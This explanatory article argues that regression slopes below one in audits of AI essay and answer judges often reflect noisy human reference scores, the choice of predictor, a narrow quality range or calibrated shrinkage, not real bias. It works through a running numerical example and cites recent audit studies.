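# Regression slopes below one in bias audits of AI judges

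## What a slope below one is and why auditors read it as bias

An AI judge is any model whose score stands in for a judgement of quality or risk, such as a language model that grades essays, a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers during training, or a risk score that estimates how likely a patient is to fall ill. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that language models now score outputs against rubrics both in benchmarks and as training rewards. To check a judge, auditors compare its scores with a reference score, usually one human rating or the average of several. Both scores are estimates of the true quality of the essay or answer, which nobody observes without error. A common audit plots the two scores against each other and fits a straight line. Perfect agreement would give a slope of one. If the line is flatter, its slope is below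 one, and auditors often conclude that the judge is biased.

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical version of the argument. The researchers took 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university, each already marked by a single academic, and had two versions of ChatGPT mark them on the same seven criteria under four prompting conditions. They then predicted the ChatGPT mark from the human mark, which they took as a "proxy for underlying essay quality". For every extra point from the human marker, the predicted ChatGPT mark rose by 0.038 points, where perfect agreement would have given a rise of one point. The predicted ChatGPT mark was about 16 points higher than the human mark for an essay the human gave 50, and about 13 points lower for an essay the human gave 80. Kay and colleagues concluded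 that the models inflate weaker work and under-reward stronger work, and Times Higher Education reported the finding in *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026).

Other audits report the same pattern under other names. In *Grading the Graders*, Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with eight instructors on 186 psychology essays. They found it more lenient on weak work and stricter on strong work, and called this "proportional bias". In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score patients' clock drawings from 0 to 5, got lines shallower than the diagonal, and called this central tendency bias. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tabulates "judge bias by ground-truth score" for three models that grade answers about images. All three overscored answers that humans had rated 1 or 2 and underscored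 those rated 5. The last two audits treat the human rating as the truth, so they count any departure from it as the judge's error.

### What the slope is made of

In the scatter plot behind such an audit, each essay is a point, with its human score on the horizontal axis and the judge's score on the vertical axis. Essays that got the same score from both lie on the diagonal. Ordinary least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points, so the line predicts the judge's average score at each human score. The line's intercept is the predicted judge score when the human score is zero, and its slope is the rise in the predicted judge score for each extra point from the human.

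The predictions in Kay and colleagues' audit are about 66 at a human mark of 50 and about 67 at a human mark of 80, which implies an almost flat line with an intercept near 64. The line crosses the diagonal at about 67, close to the average human mark of 66. It is above the diagonal to the left of that point and below the diagonal to the right. This is true of any line with a slope below one that crosses the diagonal inside the range of marks, so "inflates weak work and penalises strong work" restates the slope in words and adds no further evidence.

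The slope itself has a simple formula:

slope = correlation × (spread of the predicted score ÷ spread of the predictor)

Spread here means the standard deviation, and the correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, with 1 for a perfect fit. If the judge's scores and the human scores have the same spread, the ratio of their spreads is 1 and the slope equals the correlation, so any correlation below one gives a slope below one.

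Human raters also produce slopes below one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that the marks of paired trained raters on the same English school essays correlated at between .62 and .77, depending on the essay set. If both raters in a pair have the same spread of marks, regressing either rater's marks on the other's gives a slope equal to their correlation, which is well below one. An auditor who interpreted that slope the way auditors interpret an AI judge's would have to conclude that each rater is unfair to the essays the other rated best.

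The formula also shows that very different judges can have the same slope. A slope of 0.6 can come from a judge that ranks every essay exactly as the human does but uses only 60% of the human's spread, from one with the same spread as the human and a correlation of 0.6, or from one whose scores are 20% more spread out than the human's and correlate with them at 0.5. An imperfect correlation doesn't guarantee a slope below one either, because the slope can exceed one if the predicted scores are spread widely enough. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* warns against confusing the two. It studies a similar pattern, in which people who do badly on a test overrate themselves and people who do well underrate themselves, and reproduces it almost perfectly with a statistical model that contains no psychology.

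The formula is useful for Kay and colleagues' result, though only roughly, because their model has further terms for the marking condition and the criterion. On individual criteria, the ChatGPT marks kept between 28% and 76% of the variability of the human marks. If the two sets of marks had correlated perfectly, the slopes would have been about 0.28 to 0.76. The fitted slope of 0.038 is far lower, so most of the flatness must come from weak correlation, meaning that ChatGPT and the markers disagreed about which essays were better. Error in the human marks may explain part of this. Kay and colleagues call the reliability of those marks a "major, and possibly flawed" assumption and recommend comparison with a consensus mark. Such error flattens the line, an effect known as attenuation, but the human marks would have to be almost pure noise to bring a slope of one down to 0.038. Something was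 probably wrong with the ChatGPT marks, but the slope can't show that they were biased against good essays.

The word "regression" comes from a slope below one in data that involved no judge. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton studied how height passes from parents to children, using a table of 928 children and 205 "mid-parents". A mid-parent is the average height of a couple after scaling up the mother's. Children of tall couples were tall and children of short couples were short, but in both cases less so than their parents. In *Natural Inheritance*, Galton estimated that the children's heights differed from the average by two-thirds as much as their mid-parents' did. The parents of unusually tall sons were also, on average, less unusual than the sons, so the ratio from son back to mid-parent was well below three to two. Galton described it as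 "very far from being the converse of two-thirds". Statisticians now use "regression to the mean" for the tendency of cases that are extreme on one imperfect measure to be less extreme on another. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives a classroom example: students with extremely high midterm scores tend to get less extreme scores on the final, without having become any less able.

### Four claims that go by the name of bias

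"The judge is biased" can mean at least four things, and a slope bears on them very unequally.

Severity is a constant amount by which a judge scores above or below the reference. It doesn't affect the slope, because taking five points off every score lowers the whole line by five points without tilting it. Severity can also be large without affecting the correlation. Sunkavalli had twelve language models mark practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1000. Their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, yet all twelve correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56.

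Compression means that the judge's scores are less spread out than the reference scores. A judge can compress scores without being severe. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), the model Kimi-K2.6 was off by only 0.01 points on average on a six-point essay scale but still bunched its scores in the middle. The slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the judge's standard deviation to the reference's, so compression lowers it, but so does a weaker correlation. A low slope therefore doesn't establish compression, which an auditor can check by comparing the two standard deviations. Bland–Altman plots, which Wetzler and colleagues used alongside regression, come closer to making this comparison. They plot the difference between two scores against their average, and any overall tilt disappears when the two sets of scores are equally spread out, however weakly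 they correlate.

A slope below one is a property of the judge in one setting, a simulation that computes the judge's score from the reference score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests correction methods on such a judge, using a formula that multiplies the reference score by 0.85, shifts it down, and adds a few further distortions and some noise. In an ordinary audit, the judge scores the essay without seeing the human mark, and the fitted slope mixes the judge's scoring tendencies with the errors in both the judge's scores and the human marks.

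A judge is calibrated if the cases it scores at 80 have an average true value of 80, and likewise for every other score. To test this, an auditor has to hold the judge's score fixed and average the truth, or some stand-in for it, which puts the judge's score on the horizontal axis. The audits above instead hold the human score fixed and average the judge's, so their slopes don't show whether the judge is calibrated. This is easy to miss because Kay and colleagues call their regression a "calibration model" and Zhang and colleagues compare "calibration slopes", though both use the human score as the predictor.

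Favouritism is the most serious of the four charges. It means that the judge's expected score for two outputs, or two people, of *equal true quality* differs by group or author. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* asks whether ChatGPT favours some groups of students in this sense, citing a study in which students described as Black or White got higher scores than students described as Hispanic or whose race was not given. The group can also be a family of AI models. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) looks for "family-specific bias" by comparing a judge's scores with those of three human raters, separately for work that people had produced with GPT models and with Claude models.

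A single line fitted to all the essays can't show favouritism, because the fit doesn't use information about who wrote them. The line describes how scores change with quality, whereas favouritism means scoring essays of the same quality differently depending on the writer. The verdict "unfair to the best work" is therefore ambiguous. If a judge gives every excellent essay a 70, whoever wrote it, strong writers can fairly complain that their scores don't set them apart. But that complaint is about compression or miscalibration, and stretching the scale might be enough to fix it.

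Fitting a separate line for each group tests for bias more directly, but not conclusively. It compares people with the same reference score, and the groups can still differ in average true quality at that score. This can create a gap between the lines even when the judge favours neither group.

### A running example

A small model makes these distinctions easier to follow. Call an essay's true quality Q, and let it vary across essays with a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). A human and a judge each score the essay, and each adds an error of their own:

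human score H = Q + human error

judge's score J = Q + judge's error

Both errors average zero and have a variance of 0.5. They are independent of true quality and of each other.

Suppose true quality averages 65 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 10. Each error then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, an essay truly worth 75 gets a human mark between 68 and 82 about two times in three. True quality accounts for 1 of the 1.5 units of variance in each score, so the score's reliability, the share of variance that comes from true quality, is two-thirds. That is realistic for a human. The correlation between two raters with equal and independent errors equals their reliability, and the trained raters in Sunkavalli's data correlated at .62 to .77. Two-thirds is a little high for the judge, since the best language models in that data correlated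 with a single human rater at .51 to .69.

This judge has no severity, because its errors average zero by construction. It doesn't compress scores, because its scores are exactly as spread out as the human's. It also has no favouritism, because only true quality and chance affect its scores. But it isn't calibrated, because its very high scores are partly luck. A more accurate grader would correct for this by shrinkage, pulling uncertain scores towards the average.

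The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the two errors are independent. For instance, if the human and the judge both give long essays more credit than they deserve, their errors will be positively correlated. In every real audit, as in the example, the auditor has H and J for each essay but never Q.

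## Noisy reference scores and the choice of which score to predict

The judge in the running example has no favouritism, severity or compression, but regressing its scores on the human's marks gives a slope of 0.67 because the human's marks contain error. Predicting the human's marks from the judge's scores also gives a slope of 0.67, so the same essays can make either the judge or the human look biased.

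### How error in the reference flattens the line

The least-squares slope also equals the covariance of the two scores, which measures how much they vary together, divided by the variance of the predictor. To allow for judges that compress or stretch the scale, suppose that the judge adds b points on average for each extra point of true quality:

J = a + b × Q + judge's error

Here b is the true slope, the one an auditor would find with error-free reference scores. In the running example, a is 0 and b is 1.

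The auditor has to use H instead of Q. Since the two errors are independent of Q and of each other, H and J vary together only because both contain Q, and their covariance is b times the variance of Q. The variance of H is the variance of Q plus the variance of the human's error. Dividing the first by the second gives

slope = b × variance of Q ÷ (variance of Q + variance of human error)

The fraction is the reliability of the human score, so the fitted slope is the true slope times reliability. In the running example, the fitted slope is 1 × 1/1.5, or 0.67. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in epidemiology, gives the same formula for regressing a health outcome on a single imperfect measurement of exposure.

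The judge's own error doesn't appear in the formula. At every human mark, it moves points above and below the line equally on average, so it makes the slope harder to estimate but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

Suppose a human marks essays out of 100 and the average mark is 65. Most of the essays given 80 are somewhat weaker essays that got a lucky mark, because essays truly worth 80 or more are rare. If quality and errors follow bell curves, the average true quality of this group is 65 plus two-thirds of 15, which is 75. The judge therefore gives these essays 75 on average. An auditor who takes the human mark as the truth will report that the judge underrates excellent essays by five points. By the same arithmetic, the judge will seem to overrate essays marked 50 by five points.

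The expected flattening depends on who produced the reference scores and what they rated. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimated reliabilities for SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. A single expert's reliability was 0.45 for relevance and 0.90 for consistency with the article. If the model above held, an unbiased judge's slopes would equal these reliabilities. Averaging the three experts' scores raised the reliabilities to 0.71 and 0.96. Even these figures may be too high, because the experts saw one another's scores before their second round of rating and may have adopted each other's mistakes, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy.

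Attenuation can mislead researchers in any field that treats a slope of one as the neutral result. Some physiologists think the body compensates for exercise by spending less energy elsewhere, and they have taken a slope below one as evidence. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive* points out that the true slope could be one, with measurement error in the predictor lowering the estimate. It does not establish how much of the published result this error explains. Similarly, an auditor of AI judges can't conclude that attenuation accounts for all of a low slope just because attenuation occurs.

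The derivation also rests on two assumptions whose failures can move the slope in opposite directions. One is that the human's errors and the judge's errors are uncorrelated. If the two make some of the same mistakes, their scores covary more than true quality alone would cause. In the running example, a covariance of 0.25 between the errors would raise the slope from 0.67 to 0.83. If the errors were identical, the slope would be one even though the judge would be no more accurate than before, so a slope near one doesn't prove that a judge is good.

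The reference may also measure something other than the quality the judge is trying to score. On the same summaries, Narayanan's largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Noise in the crowd's ratings can't explain the difference, because the average of the five crowdworkers had a reliability of about 0.83. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the experts would also have failed an audit against the crowd. As Narayanan notes, reliability measures whether annotators are consistent with each other, and a correction for noise can't reveal that a consistent panel has rated the wrong thing.

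### Why the two regression lines are not inverses

Predicting the judge's score from the reference score is called direct regression, and predicting the reference score from the judge's is called reverse regression. The reverse slope is the same covariance divided by the variance of the judge's scores instead of the variance of the reference scores. In the running example, both variances are 1.5, so the reverse slope is also 1/1.5. Essays that the judge gave 80 got 75 from the human on average, so the human now seems to underrate excellent work.

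The two lines are consistent because they average over different sets of essays. The essays that the human gave 80 have an average judge score of 75. The essays that the judge gave 75 are a different set, which includes many that the human marked much lower, and their average human mark is about 72. So although the judge's score rises by two-thirds of a point on average for each point from the human, the human's does not rise by one and a half points for each point from the judge. Geometrically, reverse regression minimizes the squared horizontal distances to the line instead of the vertical ones. The product of the two slopes is always the square of the correlation, here 0.44, so the slopes can be inverses only if the correlation is perfect.

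Each line is the right answer to a different question:

| Question | Score held fixed | Slope in the example | Average at a score of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the judge give an essay with this human mark? | Human's | 0.67 | Judge gives 75 |
| What would the human give an essay with this judge score? | Judge's | 0.67 | Human gives 75 |
| How does the judge's score change with true quality? | True quality | 1 | Judge gives 80 |

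A school that wants to replace human marking with the judge needs the second answer. Anyone checking whether the judge treats good work unfairly needs the third, which neither fitted line gives directly.

The two slopes are equal here only because the human and the judge are equally noisy. If the judge is unbiased and the errors are independent, the direct slope is the reliability of the human's scores and the reverse slope is the reliability of the judge's. If a developer then reduces the judge's error variance from 0.5 to 0.1, the reverse slope rises from 0.67 to 0.91 but the direct slope stays at 0.67, so an auditor who looks only at the direct slope will see no improvement. The reverse slope can also reveal a real fault, which here is the original judge's miscalibration. Essays that this judge scored 80 have an average true quality of 75, as long as the human's errors average zero at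 every judge score.

Whether a flattened slope needs correcting depends on its use. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a company that wants to predict how a change to an AI product will affect users from how it affects offline test scores. In one example, the true effects on the test scores have a variance of 4 and the noise in measuring them has a variance of 1, so the noise multiplies the slope by 0.8. The company should use the flattened slope to predict how the next change will affect users, because its measurement of that change will be just as noisy. It has to correct the slope for noise if it wants to learn how the true effects are related.

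Noise in either variable weakens the correlation, but noise in the outcome does not change the slope. In Schultzberg's illustration, the true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, and the two sets of measurements have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The squared correlation between the measurements is the product of these three numbers, 0.24.

### How a narrow range of quality lowers the slope

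Reliability depends on both the rater and the set of outputs being rated. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), for example, the true variance comes from differences between the language models being evaluated. If those models become more alike, the true variance falls while the error stays the same, so reliability falls even though the raters work as before.

If the variance of true quality in the running example falls from 1 to 0.25 (a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10) and both errors stay the same, the human's reliability becomes 0.25 ÷ 0.75 and the slope drops from 0.67 to 0.33. For essays that the human places ten points above average, the judge's scores now average 3.3 points above average instead of 6.7. A company that audits the same judge every year with the same raters could conclude that the judge is getting worse, when the models it grades have actually become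 more similar in quality.

An auditor can check for this by subtracting one score from the other for each essay. If the true slope is one, true quality cancels and only the two errors remain. In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points both before and after the change. If the judge had become noisier, the standard deviation would have increased.

A narrower range lowers the slope when the population of essays varies less in quality, but not when the auditor selects essays from the original population by their human mark. If the auditor examines only essays that the human gave 70 or more, the slope stays at 0.67, because the judge's average at each human mark hasn't changed.

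*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a judge's results can depend on which systems are compared, although it measures agreement on which of two reports is better and not a slope. Five experts compared long research reports from six AI systems. The judge agreed with them on 83.7% of pairs from the systems they ranked first and last, but on only 43.4% of pairs from the systems they ranked first and second. Ties counted as a third possible answer, so guessing would score below 50%. Agreement between the experts also fell, from 73.1% to 55.3%, as one would expect if the second comparison was harder. But the judge agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other on the first set of pairs, and less on the second. The narrower range alone doesn't readily explain that reversal, and the judge may also have disagreed systematically with the experts about the top two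 systems.

The effect predates AI judges. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic evaluation, describes a 2020 study in which automatic metrics correlated less strongly with human ratings among the best systems and among systems of similar quality. Conversely, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding systems of varied quality to a test can inflate the correlation even if the judge can't tell the leading systems apart.

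In the extreme case, almost every output gets the same rating. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared a model's ratings of 209 conversations with the average of three human raters. On three of the eight rating dimensions, the model was within one point of the human average in at least 89% of conversations. But correlations were not very informative where the human ratings clustered at the top of the scale. On one such dimension, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement showed almost no agreement even among the humans, although they had given nearly the same ratings. A regression slope would be just as uninformative there, because the human scores barely vary.

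### When the reference is already a best estimate

So far the reference score has scattered around the truth. Statisticians call this classical error. In the opposite case, which they call Berkson error after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the truth scatters around the reference score:

Q = reference score + error independent of the reference score

The reference is then calibrated, so an unbiased judge's scores will average 75 on cases with a reference score of 75, and the slope is one. The reference still contains error, but that error doesn't lower the slope.

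*Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of islands contaminated after a nuclear accident. Researchers measure radiation at many points on each island and assign the island's average to everyone who lives there. Individual doses vary around that average, and this variation is a Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a similar case with household radon. Assigning people an exact average for their area leaves the slope unbiased if individual exposure varies equally within every area, whereas noisy individual measurements flatten it. An auditor could similarly use an AI system's average human rating over thousands of outputs as the reference score for each of them, but the reference would then no longer distinguish between outputs from the same system.

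In the running example, the auditor can turn a classical error into a Berkson error by moving each human mark a third of the way towards the average of 65, so that 80 becomes 75 and 50 becomes 55. The judge's average scores for those two groups of essays were already 75 and 55, so the direct slope is now exactly one. The judge's scores haven't changed, and neither has their correlation with the reference. The reverse slope falls from 0.67 to 0.44 because the adjusted marks are less spread out.

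Averaging a few raters isn't enough to produce a Berkson error, because the average still scatters around the truth. With three independent raters as noisy as the human in the example, the error variance falls to a third of 0.5, which raises the reliability and the slope to 0.86. Individual markers might be closer to the Berkson case if they stay near the middle of the scale whenever they are unsure. The human marks in a real audit could contain both kinds of error, so an auditor can't necessarily work out the amount of flattening from how much the raters disagree.

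### Judges that only pass or fail

Many AI judges give a verdict of correct or incorrect instead of a score. Two numbers describe the errors of such a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to work out the share of a system's outputs that the judge will pass. It passes some of the correct outputs and, by mistake, some of the incorrect ones:

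judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives a straight line:

judge's pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

In Lee and colleagues' main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so the line has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 0.3 and crosses the diagonal at a true rate of 75%. The judge overrates every system below that point and underrates every system above it, although its error rates are the same for all of them.

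This flattening can occur even when the reference has no error. A pass/fail judge, unlike one that gives scores, can't make errors that average zero at every level of quality. It can err only by failing a correct output or passing an incorrect one, so its mistakes pull the pass rates of good and bad systems towards each other.

When an auditor compares two systems, the intercept cancels and the observed gap equals the true gap times sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's index). Suppose one system is right 70% of the time and another 60%. The judge in the example passes 72% of the first system's outputs and 66% of the second's, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

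Errors in human labels can distort the factor itself. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth when they estimate a judge's error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain mistakes, such estimates measure agreement with the annotator rather than with the correct answer. Suppose that half of the outputs are correct and that human annotators accurately label 90% of the correct outputs and 90% of the incorrect ones, with mistakes independent of the judge's. The judge's apparent sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.84 and its apparent specificity from 0.7 to 0.64, so the apparent factor falls from 0.6 to 0.48. If 90% of the outputs are correct, the apparent factor is only 0.29, because half of the outputs that the annotators reject are actually correct. A pass/fail judge can therefore also look worse just because the systems it grades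 have improved.

The simple rescaling holds only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. In an example from Schultzberg, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 compares an old version of a product, which is correct 63% of the time, with a new one that is correct 65% of the time. With equal error rates, the 2-point improvement would appear as 1.7 points. But if the judge's sensitivity is three percentage points lower for the new version, it wrongly fails another 3% of that version's correct outputs, which lowers its measured score by 1.95 points. The improvement then appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Testing more outputs would reduce the random error in this result but not the bias.

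Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the key, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. One judge, Mistral Large, marked about 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct and only 75% of Gemma's. The other judge was a Gemma model and had almost the same imbalance, so a preference for its own model family can't explain it.

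Such a reversal is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than a shrunken gap. A judge that is better than chance and has equal error rates for both systems can shrink the gap between them, but can reverse it only through sampling error. The inequality is harder to interpret in Fiedler's data because the judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer, while the answer key covered only the final answer. Gemma may have reached more of its correct answers through reasoning that a fair judge would reject.

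A gap of the right size doesn't prove that a judge's error rates are equal either. On Fiedler's law questions, Gemma was truly ahead by 2.6 points, and the judge, Mistral Large, put it ahead by 2.5. But the judge passed about 70% of both models' answers when only about a third were correct. Its Youden's index was 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other. If its error rates had been equal for both models, with an index in that range, it would have measured a gap of about 0.4 points. The measured gap was nearly right only because the judge overrated both models by almost the same amount.

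## Why an accurate grader's scores vary less than true quality

The original judge in the running example isn't calibrated, because its very high scores are partly luck. A developer can correct for this, which makes the judge more accurate but also lowers the slope in an ordinary audit.

### Shrinkage and Kelley's formula

A grader has only imperfect evidence about an essay, and essays of different true quality can produce the same evidence. Suppose that three essays look equally good to a grader but are truly worth 65, 75 and 85. If it gives all three a 75, its squared errors are 100, 0 and 100, which average 67. If it gives all three an 80, the average is 92. In general,

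expected squared error = variance of true quality given the evidence + (score − average true quality given the evidence)²

The grader can reduce the first term only by getting better evidence. The second term is zero when the score equals the average true quality of essays with the same evidence, so reporting that average minimizes the average squared error. A grader that minimized the average absolute error would report the median instead.

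For a single population, a formula from the psychologist Truman Kelley estimates this average from an observed score:

estimate = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × population mean

The judge's reliability is two-thirds and the essays average 65, so an observed score of 80 becomes an estimate of 75 (two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 65). Brennan (2012) points out in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that a reliability of zero would make every estimate equal the population mean, while a reliability of one would leave every score unchanged. The formula assumes that average true quality rises in a straight line with the observed score, as it does when quality and errors follow bell curves.

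Shrinking the scores changes the sense in which they are unbiased. The original judge is right on average only among essays of the same true quality, while the shrunken judge is right on average among essays with the same score. No grader with imperfect evidence can achieve both, because the first requires scores that vary more than true quality and the second requires scores that vary less. In the running example, shrinkage cuts the average squared error from 50 to 33, so the typical error falls from 7.1 points to 5.8.

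### Why calibrated scores give a slope of one in only one direction

Call the shrunken score S. By definition it equals the average true quality given the evidence, so true quality can differ from it only by a remainder that averages zero whatever the evidence:

Q = S + remainder

The shrunken judge is therefore calibrated, and regressing true quality on its scores gives a line through the origin with a slope of one.

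Because the remainder averages zero at every score, it is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of Q and S is then just the variance of S, and the variance of Q is the variance of S plus the variance of the remainder. The slope of the opposite regression follows:

slope of score on truth = variance of S ÷ variance of Q

This ratio is the share of the variance in true quality that the score explains. It is below one unless the evidence is perfect, so a calibrated grader's scores must vary less than true quality.

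Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, give an example with three measurements that correlate with a hidden trait at .3, .5 and .7. The best estimate of the trait weights them by .14, .28 and .57 and explains 58% of the trait's variance, compared with 51% for their simple sum. On average, the trait rises by one unit for each unit of the best estimate, but the estimate rises by only .58 for each unit of the trait.

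Their other example shows that the result holds even when the relationship between score and truth isn't linear. A test with three right-or-wrong questions has only eight possible patterns of answers, and the best estimates of ability range from 0.96 standard deviations below average to 1.22 above. Someone whose true ability is two or three standard deviations above average therefore can't get an estimate higher than 1.22, and the average estimate plotted against true ability is a curve. The regression of true ability on the estimate is still a straight line with a slope of one.

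In the running example, the shrunken judge has these slopes:

| Regression | Original judge | Shrunken judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on true quality | 1 | 0.67 |
| Judge's score on human mark | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| True quality on judge's score | 0.67 | 1 |
| Human mark on judge's score | 0.67 | 1 |

The slope is 0.44 because shrinkage multiplies it by 0.67 and error in the human marks multiplies it by 0.67 again. An auditor who regresses the judge's shrunken scores on the human marks will find that essays marked 80 get about 72 from the judge and essays marked 50 get about 58. The apparent unfairness to good essays has grown from five points to eight, even though shrinkage made the judge more accurate. The judge's correlation with the human marks is still 0.67, because shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't change a correlation.

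Better evidence would raise the slope, but only up to a limit. If the error variance of the judge's raw scores fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the best amount of shrinkage would be much smaller, and the slope on true quality would rise to 0.91. The slope on the human marks would still be only 0.61, and even a perfect judge would have a slope of only 0.67 on those marks.

### A test for the amount of shrinkage

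To check whether a judge shrinks its scores by the right amount, an auditor can regress true quality on score. A slope of one means the shrinkage is right. A slope below one means too little shrinkage, because the judge's high scores are too high and its low scores too low. A slope above one means too much shrinkage. If the judge in the example kept only one-third of each raw score's distance from the average, instead of two-thirds, the slope would be 2, and essays it scored 70 would have an average true quality of 75.

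The slope tests only whether the scores vary by the right amount for the judge's evidence. Scoring every essay too harshly by the same amount doesn't change the slope, so the auditor also has to check that average scores match average quality. A slope of one also doesn't show that the judge's evidence is good. A judge that used only an essay's length could pass by giving every essay the average quality of essays that long.

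True quality can't be observed, so the auditor has to use human marks instead. This works if the errors in those marks average zero at every judge score, which is why the last two rows of the shrunken judge's column are equal. It fails if the human and the judge make some of the same mistakes. If their errors had the covariance of 0.25 from the previous section, the regression of the human mark on the shrunken judge's score would have a slope of 1.25. The auditor would conclude that the judge shrinks its scores too much, even though it shrinks them by the right amount.

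### Whether language models shrink their scores in this way

A model trained to minimize squared error should learn to pull its scores toward the average. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) explains why this holds even though developers train essay scorers on imperfect human marks. Minimizing squared error leads the model to predict the average mark for essays with given features. If the errors in the marks average zero, this is also the average true quality of those essays, so the model can learn to predict that average even though its training data never shows true quality directly.

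The argument depends on how true quality is defined. The paper follows classical test theory, in which an essay's true score can be the average mark that a whole population of raters would give it. If all those raters give long essays too much credit, the extra credit is part of the true score, and a well-trained model will reproduce it. The model also learns the average score of its training essays. If a school used the shrunken judge on a class whose essays averaged 75 instead of 65, with the same spread, the judge would still pull scores towards 65, and the class average would be 3.3 points too low. The regression of true score on the judge's score would still have a slope of one, so the error would appear only in the intercept.

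Many AI judges are zero-shot graders, which work from instructions alone, without marked examples. Nobody has trained them to minimize squared error on the essays they grade, so they may give the most likely mark instead of the average one, and they may not pull scores towards the right average or by the right amount.

Language models sometimes behave as if they combined evidence with a prior, an expectation formed before seeing the evidence. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) had models estimate lengths, locations, distances and durations in synthetic tasks. In one of the line-length tasks, Llama-4 Maverick's answers regressed towards the mean much as people's do. More capable models tended to behave in a way consistent with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a prior, but some highly accurate models did not. Accuracy on such tasks therefore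 doesn't establish that a model allows for its own uncertainty.

Priors from language models are also of mixed quality. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models to guess the coefficients of regressions that had little data. Compared with the best conventional prior, the guesses clearly reduced error on one of four benchmarks, by 5.8%, reduced it marginally on two and increased it on the fourth. On 18 further problems, they helped on six and hurt on four. The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. When Zou and Liu used the data to set how strongly estimates were pulled towards the guesses, a wrong guess did a quarter as much harm as under a fixed default. Averaging 20 guesses was no more accurate than using one, because the guesses shared most of their errors. Although the study tested regression coefficients rather than essay marks, a grader also needs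 an average to pull towards and a strength for the pull.

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It changed only the numerical scale that judges used, so an ideal grader's scores should match, apart from rounding, once converted to a common 100-point scale. But 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a five-point scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding could explain many of the smaller differences, since neighbouring marks on a five-point scale are at least 20 points apart after conversion. It is a less likely explanation for the largest fall in a benchmark average, which was 7.5 points on a set of chatbot tasks called Arena-Hard.

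A grader's average score can also be wrong. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings averaged 6.97, but one Llama judge gave nearly everything an 8. A grader with almost no evidence does best to give everything nearly the same score, but only if that score is the true average.

### Why human raters stay near the middle

People also tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, a pattern psychologists call central tendency. The Bayesian account explains this as shrinkage. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* applies this account to judgements of body size on a scale from 1 to 7. The observer averages what they see with what they expect, weighting each in proportion to its precision (the inverse of its variance). This averaging biases individual judgements towards the mean but can reduce the overall error. If the expectation matches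 the actual population, the result is Kelley's formula.

The Bayesian account predicts that people rely more on the average when their evidence is worse. Xiang, Graeber and colleagues, in *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, had 300 people estimate the number of dots in displays shown for either a tenth of a second or two seconds. Before each block of trials, they told participants the average number of dots in that block. Estimates rose by less than one dot for each extra dot shown and shifted towards the block's average, and both effects were stronger after the short display. Participants typed a number, so they had no marked endpoints to avoid. Xiang and colleagues consider the results consistent with Bayesian models but don't claim that only such models can explain them.

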